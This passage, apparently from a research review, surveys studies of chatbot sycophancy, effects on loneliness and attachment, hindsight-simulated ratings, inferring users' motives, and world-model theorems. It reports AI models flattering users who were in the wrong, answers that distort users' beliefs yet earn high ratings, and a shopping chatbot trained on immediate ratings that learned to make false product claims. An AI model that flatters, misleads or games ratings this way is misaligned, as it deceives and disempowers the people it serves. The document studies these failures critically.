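Real people also give good ratings to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven leading AI models still told the posters that they were not at fault in 51% of cases, on average.

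The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The table shows the differences flattery made. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

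| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, such as by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. We can be confident that the advice caused these differences because the researchers assigned it at random. But the experiments compared flattering advice with more critical advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical advice making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they went on to do.

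Being less willing to apologise doesn't always make someone worse off. If Omar's sister has bullied him for years, he may be better off not ringing her, and a chatbot has only his account to go on. But the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. That leaves someone who wanted an outside opinion worse off, whatever they decide to do.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary use by having an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential*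 for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a man's belief that his family is spying on him, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends in a courtship.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

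Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had actually acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then feeling that "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs, and most of these people still held those beliefs.

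This suggests that ratings reflect harm only once a person has noticed it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified many of the harmful actions by looking for users who expressed regret, and those users are also likely to give bad ratings. The study is also observational. Only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more careful answers.

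High ratings for such conversations don't necessarily lead to a more disempowering model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were, so it neither shared the bias in the raw ratings nor corrected for it.

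### Loneliness, advice and attachment over several weeks

A flattering answer may have little effect on someone who soon forgets it, so researchers have also studied people who use chatbots for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

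On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But people chose how long to talk to it, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

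The random assignment gives better evidence about the design of the chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. These comparisons need some care because the voices also led people to talk for longer. People spent the most time with the engaging voice, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but it wasn't clearly worse for them. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that a more engaging chatbot must be more harmful.

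People also like the advice they get from chatbots. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reported two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such advice improves people's lives, using a randomised trial with 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and that the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

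The advice did not improve their wellbeing. This is evidence against a large short-term benefit, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. One conversation is a small part of a fortnight, and a sensible decision about a career may take years to bring any benefit. People also don't follow such advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

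*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether people become attached to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

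| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot (0–100) | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful they found it (0–100) | No clear difference | No clear change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 | Sadness rose with all versions, and faster with warm ones |
| Feeling understood and connected (0–100) | +10.3 | The feeling faded with all versions, and faster with warm ones |
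| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |
| Emotional health | No clear difference | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health, including loneliness | No clear difference | Measured at the start and end |

People who talked to the warm versions enjoyed them less as the weeks went on but grew more attached, becoming sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. About 23% of all participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will develop it.

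Some of the results don't fit the comparison with addiction. At the end of the trial, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but on average they were no more likely to do so with the warm versions than with the cold ones. More warmth didn't always produce more attachment either, since people liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it. After 20 conversations, people still found the warm versions more engaging. A developer that waited four weeks to collect ratings would therefore still have some reason to make its chatbot warm, though less than if it had collected them earlier.

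The lack of any effect on health is informative because the trial was large. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably smaller than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook. But results from healthy adults who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may not apply well to someone who is isolated and talks to one all evening.

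The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People assigned to discuss their emotions and personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once. Those who discussed politics had better emotional health than these people, and those who discussed their emotions had about the same. This suggests the emotional conversations were unhelpful rather than harmful, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or many, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

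People who choose to use companion apps may differ even more from those who don't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) that observational studies, such as one by Yutong Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026), can't separate the effects of AI from differences that already existed in people's social lives. But Denton and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness and improved longer-term wellbeing among people who already had some friends.

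Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Of the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most weren't using it mainly for company.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt that they had more social support. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing didn't clearly change, and neither did the time they spent working. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT.

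Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Those who had taken the longer break also reported more competence and autonomy, two of the needs in self-determination theory. These gains are less certain because they did not appear at the end of the break, and only 442 of the 625 people answered this last survey.

Random assignment supports the conclusion that the longer break reduced loneliness, but the experiment has some weaknesses. Everyone knew how long they had to go without AI, and those who managed two weeks received $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The experiment also excluded people who would refuse to give up AI for $40 a week, who may have been the people who depended on it most.

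If the result holds up, ratings can miss a harm for reasons other than flattery. An assistant can give someone a good recipe, and deserve her thumbs-up, but also remove her reason to ring her mother. She may still be right to use it. The experiment found no improvement in overall wellbeing from giving up AI, and the help may be worth a small increase in loneliness.

### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for developers' focus on immediate preferences at the expense of longer-term consequences. They think AI benefits people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of identity in the short term, but that repeated use can damage each of these. In one year-long study they cite, AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise.

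The article reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Trials of chatbots support part of its diagnosis well. People enjoyed a warm chatbot less over time than their first impressions suggested, and they rated flattering advice highly even though it made them less willing to repair their relationships. The evidence that chatbots harm most users' wellbeing is much weaker. Several trials found no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing, though a few weeks may be too short for someone to lose a skill or a friend.

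Waiting longer doesn't help if a developer then measures the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems have moved from clicks towards "long-term value", but companies usually measure that value by whether people keep using the product. By this standard, a woman who no longer enjoys her chatbot but is too attached to leave would count as a success. They want developers to balance short-term and long-term goals, and to be explicit about whose welfare they are promoting and by what standard, rather than replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of wellbeing.

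### Asking people after they know what happened

One way to make ratings less short-sighted is to collect them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, consider a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot tells him that a particular model has it. He is pleased, gives the chatbot a high rating and buys the television, which turns out not to be 8K. When he gave the rating, he had to predict how his purchase would turn out, and the chatbot had influenced his prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating measure

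immediate value = E[*U* | what he believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[*U* | a separate prediction of what will happen],

where *U* is how useful the purchase is to him and E is its expected value. A chatbot can increase the immediate value by making him too optimistic. If the separate prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told him, exaggerating the television's qualities won't improve the predicted outcome.

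Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people make bad purchases for training would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the shopper's decision and its result. A simulated judge saw the result before giving a rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They used it to train small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, and trained others on immediate ratings for comparison.

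They scored each shopping decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who needed an 8K television and paid £2,000 when the cheapest cost £1,500 would score 0.75.

As the researchers trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims about products. When they trained it on hindsight ratings instead, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

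The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 real people. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about several products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

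| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the second chatbot. But people who used it made much better decisions, and their satisfaction didn't fall when they learned the results.

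This is strong evidence that hindsight can correct ratings that depend on false expectations, but weaker evidence about flattery. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. We also learn little about wellbeing from the experiment, because the researchers told people what to want. A shopper who gets the 8K television he asked for counts as a good result even if he can't afford it or would have been happier spending the money on a holiday.

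### Does hindsight require a model of motives?

The method that Liang and colleagues used requires predicting what the shopper will do and what will happen as a result, then judging that result. It does not explain why he wants 8K resolution, or whether he wants it to impress his neighbours. So a predictive model of the person can be enough when the mistake is about facts.

Hindsight might also help with some mistakes about temptation. The owner of the smart pantry could say every morning whether he was glad he had eaten the Doritos the night before. A pantry trained on those answers could learn to order small bags without a theory of self-control. This training would still rely on the normative assumption that his judgement in the morning counts for more than his choice in the evening.

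A later judgement isn't always a better one. A man who came to believe that his family was spying on him because a chatbot agreed with him might still be grateful to it a year later. His judgement of the chatbot wouldn't be very reliable until someone corrected his beliefs. People looking back would also overlook losses they had adapted to.

In other cases, people can't know how a chatbot has affected them, however long they wait. Someone who is slightly lonelier because she uses ChatGPT can't compare her life with the one she would have had without it. Zhao and colleagues could detect the difference only by comparing two randomly assigned groups. A developer could compare two versions of an assistant in the same way, without a model of anyone's motives. The developer would still have to decide how much convenience to give up to reduce loneliness.

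The case for modelling motives is stronger where developers can't wait for the results. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations that unfold over a long time and in several stages. Suppose two men talk to a chatbot every evening. One has just moved to a new city and wants company until he makes friends, while the other is avoiding the friends he has. Their conversations may look much the same this week, and both men may rate them five stars, but the chatbot could help the first man through a hard month and make it easier for the second to stay at home. With enough records of similar people, a predictive model might learn to tell the two men apart. Without those records, knowing why each man uses the chatbot could help a system anticipate how it will affect him.

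## Does inferring people's motives make AI systems more helpful?

A direct test of the means claim would give some people an assistant that infers their motives and others an otherwise identical assistant, then compare how the two groups fare. Several research groups published similar experiments in 2026, but these mostly compare what the assistants say or propose, not what happens to people afterwards.

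### Motives from a few days of screenshots

Zhao and colleagues developed behaviour latticing to get past the inversion problem, which the smart pantry illustrates. A language model first turns a record of what someone does, such as her chats or screenshots of her computer, into factual observations. One observation was that Amy asked ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretical and then rejected the result as pretentious. A reasoning model then reads all the observations from one day, groups those that recur or conflict, and writes a claim about the motive behind each group. It groups the claims from several days in the same way to write more general ones. It inferred that Amy wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. The researchers stopped at three layers (observations, daily claims and claims across days) because adding too many could make the claims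 too abstract.

One observation can belong to several groups, which is useful because the same behaviour can have different motives. Someone who juggles many administrative tasks may be overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra work in her lab, or avoiding something harder if her most important tasks are unfinished. The groups can also connect behaviours that seem unrelated. One participant checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his peers' salaries, and the system inferred that he often judged himself by external measures. He knew he did all three but had never connected them.

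In the first study, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated the system's claims about their motives, along with statements from an existing method that mostly records facts and preferences. They gave 174 ratings in total, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Claims about motives | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Depth ("reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do") | 1.17 | −0.37 |
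| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the claims about motives were deeper without being less accurate. The difference in depth was large and clearly not due to chance, but depth here means only that the claims seemed important to the people they described, and a claim can seem important without being true. The conclusion about accuracy is weaker. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss. We should also expect some loss, because it is easier to be wrong about why a man uses a timer than about whether he uses one. People are also not always good judges of their own motives, as the experiment with cocaine users showed.

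Some of the mistakes concerned what was good for the person. The system noticed that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but didn't think he should cook less. The system's judgement was a normative assumption that came from a language model and that nobody had chosen. The system inferred that another participant wanted to engage deeply with her studies but relied on AI when she was short of time, much like the student with the homework. But she said that several claims about her were skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break.

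A second study, with 12 other people, tested whether claims about motives lead to better help. An agent called Dawn used three days of recordings to infer each person's motives and the last day to find tasks the person was working on. For each task, it picked the two most relevant claims and proposed actions based on them. A comparison agent proposed actions using only facts about the task, such as who was co-writing a grant proposal.

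One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. The comparison agent offered to outline the report for her. Dawn had inferred that she used social media to cope with difficult tasks, especially when the work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with clear end points and scheduled breaks. Participants rated 140 such proposals for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7.

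| | Dawn | Comparison agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses underlying needs | 4.60 | 3.84 | Significant (t = 2.69, p = 0.01) |
| Immediately useful | 4.87 | 4.87 | None |
| Novel | 3.59 | 3.16 | Not significant (p = 0.07) |

This gives the means claim some support. People thought Dawn's proposals met their needs better, with no loss of immediate usefulness. But Dawn also drew on three days of their activity that the comparison agent didn't use. An agent with plain facts from those days, such as how often the woman opened Instagram while writing, might have suggested the breaks without inferring why she opened it. We can't tell from the study whether the benefit came from inferring motives or just from having more information.

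The participants were also rating proposals that no one had acted on yet. When the researchers had agents carry out a sample of the proposed actions, the agents completed 72% of them, and participants rated the quality on average between "somewhat poorly" and "neither poorly nor well". A better agent would presumably do better, but a proposal such as a schedule of breaks helps only if the person follows it.

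### What an explicit inference step adds

In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated town with five characters to separate the effect of inference from the effect of information. Anyone can see where a character is and what she is doing, but an assistant needs a tool to look up her mood, her plans, what she believes about the others and whether she is free.

A user who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether he can talk to her. Before answering, AURA writes down the literal question, some things the user might want to know, and a score from 0 to 1 for the gap between them. The score limits how many lookups the assistant can make, and here a score of 0.6 allows three. The assistant makes two, finds that Lin Wei is busy, and tells the user both where she is and that she is busy.

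The researchers wrote 100 questions of this kind, each with an unstated need, and ran each system on them three times. A language model scored from 0 to 1 how well each answer covered the unstated need.

| System | Coverage of unstated needs |
|---|---|
| Answers the literal question, with no lookups | 0.223 |
| Can make lookups, with no explicit inference | 0.733 |
| Infers the need, which sets the number of lookups and suggests which to make | 0.804 |
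| Infers the need, but uses it only to set the number of lookups | 0.827 |

The ability to look things up accounts for 0.510 of the 0.581 improvement from the first system to the third, or about 88%, and explicit inference accounts for the other 12%. However, the second system's underlying model must also do some inference, because it couldn't choose to look up whether Lin Wei is free without inferring something about why the user is asking. The comparison therefore shows that adding a separate inference step helps a little, but it doesn't show that understanding the user is unimportant.

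The effect depended on the question. Explicit inference improved coverage by 0.29 when the user wanted to know if someone was free, because a question like "Where is Lin Wei?" doesn't mention availability. It made no clear difference to questions about what one character believed about another, which already indicate what to look up. It reduced coverage by 0.09 for questions about "latent goals", the characters' unspoken plans. A confident guess about what the user wants can narrow a search too early. For example, when asked if anyone was setting up something for the next day, AURA spent all its lookups on one character and missed another's plan for a hike. The system without explicit inference listed everyone first and found the plan.

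The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. The assistant did best when it used the inference to decide how much to look up and then made the lookups in a fixed order. Its more specific guesses about which lookups to make slightly hurt its performance.

Inferring motives poorly can be worse than not inferring them at all. In a smaller test with 25 questions, coverage fell from 0.803 to 0.368 when simple keyword rules replaced the language model for estimating the gap. The system with no explicit inference scored 0.640 on the same questions. The language model also needed a few worked examples to estimate the gap well. Without them, its advantage over the system with no explicit inference shrank to 0.035, which could be due to chance.

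These results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that both wrote the answers and scored them. The advantage was similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, so the result isn't just a model favouring its own work. But when eight volunteers compared 50 pairs of answers from the second and third systems, with the true state of the town in front of them, they rated AURA's answers about equally helpful (3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.37) and less accurate (3.65 compared with 3.93). AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and an assistant that tries to address everything a user might have meant has more chances to be wrong. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that AURA's lookups did not support a larger share of what it said.

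### How much do models miss?

Explicitly inferring people's motives can help more if models often miss what people leave unsaid. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (February 2026) tested whether they do, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user asks an agent to connect her colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is set to play mostly through the right earbud, so the agent has to find the audio settings, send the same sound to both earbuds, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the settings change. In other scenarios, the agent has to avoid deleting files that have no backup, or remove internal comments about pricing before forwarding emails to a vendor.

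GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario. Its failure rate in ordinary use could be different, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, and the agents couldn't ask the user anything. Developers have also released much stronger models since February, so these results don't show how well current models would do.

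The reasons for failure are more likely to carry over. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have discovered what it needed to know. As in the simulated town, a large part of the problem was that agents didn't look for this information. They often acted without checking the calendar or existing settings, or turned on a feature without the other settings it depended on. Letting models think for longer raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

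*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) used real conversations instead of invented scenarios. When someone replies to a chatbot with a correction or a further request, the reply often reveals what they had hoped for. The researchers used such replies to extract 34,876 expectations from 12,000 conversations, about three per conversation. They then showed models only the first message and asked them to predict the expectations. Even with ten guesses per message, the best model covered only about 40% of the expectations.

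The study tested GPT-4o and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All were small or old by the time the study appeared, so newer models may do considerably better. Some of the expectations may also have been impossible to predict. For example, a person who asks for a funnier draft may not have wanted humour until she read the first one.

Li and colleagues also tried to improve answers by modelling users' expectations. They trained a small component to turn a user's message into a numerical signal about what the user probably expects, and fed this signal to a language model without changing the model's own parameters. For comparison, they trained the language model directly on answers that met people's expectations, with no separate representation of those expectations. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they met users' expectations.

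| Model | Original | Trained on good answers | With a model of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.39 | 2.44 | 2.50 |

Modelling expectations helped, but imitating good answers also produced most of the gain for Llama and about half of the gain for Mistral. The result was similar in the simulated town, where a separate inference step added a little to what the system could already do.

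Expectations are also wants, not needs. If the student's second message is "make it sound less like AI", she expected an essay that would get past her teacher. An assistant that predicted this would satisfy her sooner, but she would learn no more about the French Revolution.

### Inferring a desire and then ignoring it

Even a correct inference is useful only if it affects what the system does. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a model negotiating over supplies. The model correctly answers "firewood" when asked what its partner wants, but offers him water when told only to continue the negotiation. Dragan worried about this gap between knowledge and action. The model makes a sensible offer if the instructions tell it to consider his state of mind first.

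To find out what the model represented as it read a dialogue, the researchers copied its internal activity into a second copy of the model and asked that copy about the negotiators' beliefs, desires and intentions. They could recover this information best from the early layers, and less well from later layers, nearer the model's output. They then trained the early layers so that the second copy answered these questions correctly, and used the trained model to generate dialogue.

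With Llama-3-8B, human judges' ratings of how well the replies reflected the partner's state of mind rose from 0.165 to 0.485 on a 0-to-1 scale. Their ratings of negotiating strategy rose less, from 0.460 to 0.595. More conventional training on the same questions about states of mind raised the strategy rating to 0.560, so most of the gain in strategy didn't depend on the new method.

Before training, Llama-3-8B identified the negotiators' desires correctly only 40–45% of the time, and their intentions 12–18% of the time. Many of its bad offers may have followed from these errors, although in the firewood example it seems to have inferred what its partner wanted and failed to use it. Newer and larger models may be better at both inferring motives and using those inferences.

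Negotiation is also an odd test of helpfulness. A negotiator who knows that his partner badly wants firewood can either give it to him or demand more for it. Li and colleagues scored how effectively the model negotiated, not how well its partner did. A company could use the same ability to infer motives to exploit its users.

### Asking instead of inferring

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants could also ask. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a man who tells a banking chatbot to pay his rent. He expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from his current account and leaves him overdrawn, which it would have avoided by asking him first.

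In November 2026, researchers tested several open models on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each puzzle included a person's plan and some of her goals, and the model had to work out the full set. The plan contained clues to the hidden goals, but she had based it on mistaken beliefs about the starting position, so the model couldn't assume the plan's result was what she wanted. None of the models asked a question unprompted, although the instructions called for an immediate answer.

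The researchers then told three of the models to ask questions first. Another model, which knew the person's goals, answered as that person. Asking raised the share of block-stacking puzzles in which Google's Gemma identified exactly the right hidden goals from 18% to 55%. But Alibaba's Qwen, the strongest model without questions, got the complete set of goals right less often in four of the five kinds of puzzle after asking. It added goals the person didn't have in about 36% of its answers, up from 11%.

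Sikes and Sreedharan consider the results inconclusive. The simulated person sometimes listed her goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes said false things. Real people would make different mistakes and would lose patience with an assistant that asked too many questions. The experiment does suggest that asking is itself a skill, because a model has to choose a useful question and interpret the reply correctly.

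Asking works best for what people know and can put into words. The man with the rent to pay knows which account he wants to use. The student may know why she enrolled, and one question could tell an assistant more than observing her Sunday nights for a month. But the man who blames his job for irritability caused by going to bed at 2 a.m. would sincerely give the wrong answer. To help him, a system would need other evidence, such as when he uses his phone.

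### Who decides what someone needs?

None of these experiments measured wellbeing. In the simulated town and the iPhone scenarios, the researchers decided what the user needed, and a language model scored the results. This is reasonable for goal needs. For example, two people who want to share a podcast need sound in both earbuds. Independent experts also checked that each iPhone scenario reflected expectations most people would share. Some scenarios, such as those about irreplaceable files, involve serious harm. But a system could pass every scenario by helping people do what they had already decided to do, so the scenarios don't test whether it would recognise a request that was bad for the person making it.

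Behaviour latticing comes closest to testing this, because participants rated how well each proposal addressed their "underlying personal needs". They evidently distinguished this from usefulness, since they preferred Dawn's proposals on only one of the two measures. But each participant had to decide what she needed and predict whether a proposal would provide it, and people can be wrong about both. For example, most people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but they were no better off for it.

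A better test would randomly assign people to one of three assistants for several months. The first would know only about the task at hand, the second would also have facts about the person's recent behaviour, and the third would have those facts plus inferences about the person's motives. For students, the researchers could compare how well each group wrote without help at the end of the year, and how well they slept. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit would come from the facts about behaviour, and inferring motives would have added nothing. The researchers could also ask the students to rate each proposal when they first saw it, as Zhao and colleagues did. If high ratings for meeting needs went with better writing at the end of the year, developers could use those ratings as a quick guide to what helps.

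## Can an AI system serve people without modelling their motives?

Inferring people's motives could improve an assistant without being necessary. The means claim is the stronger view that a system can serve people's needs or wellbeing *only* by modelling their motives. A proof that every capable helper must contain such a model would establish the claim, and a system that helped people just as well without one would refute it. Researchers have proved a theorem that sounds like the proof needed to establish the claim, and they have built systems that are meant to work something like the system that would refute it.

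### Capable agents have to predict

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers intended it to. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent could do without an internal model of the world because it could look at the world and react.

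The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent has at least two actions and can see which state it is in. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other eventually, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another must never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent counts as capable if its chance of achieving any goal with up to *n* sub-goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who knows only how this agent would act for each goal can then estimate *P*, the true chance that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

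√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof offers the agent pairs of alternatives. Suppose an assistant can dim Nadia's screen when she stays up watching videos, and she goes to bed 30% of the times it does so. Before the next ten dimmings, the assistant must commit to one of two goals, either that she goes to bed at most twice or that she goes to bed more than twice. A perfect assistant picks "more than twice", which has a 62% chance. If we raise the threshold from two to three, it picks "at most three times", which has a 65% chance. Because it switches at three out of ten, we can infer that each dimming has about a 30% chance of sending her to bed, although the assistant never stated a probability. Longer goals give more precise estimates. With 101 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1, the estimate would be within about 7 percentage points.

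An agent doesn't need such a model if all its goals concern the next step. To choose between dimming the screen and playing a chime, the assistant has to know which works more often, but not how often either works. Even an agent with long-term goals can be ignorant of rare events. But the result seems to hold when some of the assumptions are not fully met. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some of their goals.

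*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with more room to fail could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also extends to agents that can't fully see which state they are in, but only if their goals concern the true state. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can succeed while knowing nothing about the world.

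Because people's feelings are hidden, it matters whether an assistant's goal concerns what a person says or how she feels. If the goal is for a user, Nadia, to say she is rested, the assistant may only have to learn what gets her to say it. To reliably achieve the goal of her being rested, it would have to know how likely its actions are to leave her rested. But developers would need some way to tell whether she was rested before they could train or test such an assistant.

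### From prediction to motives

Richens and colleagues say little about people, mentioning social cognition only as one of the things a world model can support. But people are part of the environment of any system that has to work with them, which suggests that a capable helper must predict how they will respond.

The theorem's assumptions fit people poorly. Nadia may get used to the dimmed screen, which would change the chances. She can't return to being twenty, and nobody can observe her whole state of mind. So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to her. Its conclusion is still plausible, because it is hard to see how an assistant could help someone through months of study without some idea of what she would do next.

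A model can predict Nadia's behaviour without representing her motives. It has to include the 30% chance that she goes to bed when the screen dims. She might want sleep but usually give in to temptation, or she might want videos but sometimes get too tired to watch them. Both hypotheses can imply the same 30%, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even with complete knowledge of her behaviour, we couldn't tell which is right without a further assumption.

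Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. In planning, an agent uses a goal and a model of the environment to work out what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer uses the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment to work out its goal. Their theorem uses the agent's behaviour and goal to recover the model of the environment. In Nadia's case, the goal is the one someone has given the assistant, not one of her own. An assistant told to keep her awake would need the same predictions as one told to get her to bed.

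The model doesn't have to include every cause either. If Nadia's low mood and her late-night viewing occur together, an agent may achieve all its goals without knowing which causes the other. However, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is closer to a model of motives. If Nadia watches videos because she is lonely, she may stop when a friend moves in, but if she watches because each video starts automatically, she may not. An assistant that had to keep helping her after such a change would need to know something about why she watches.

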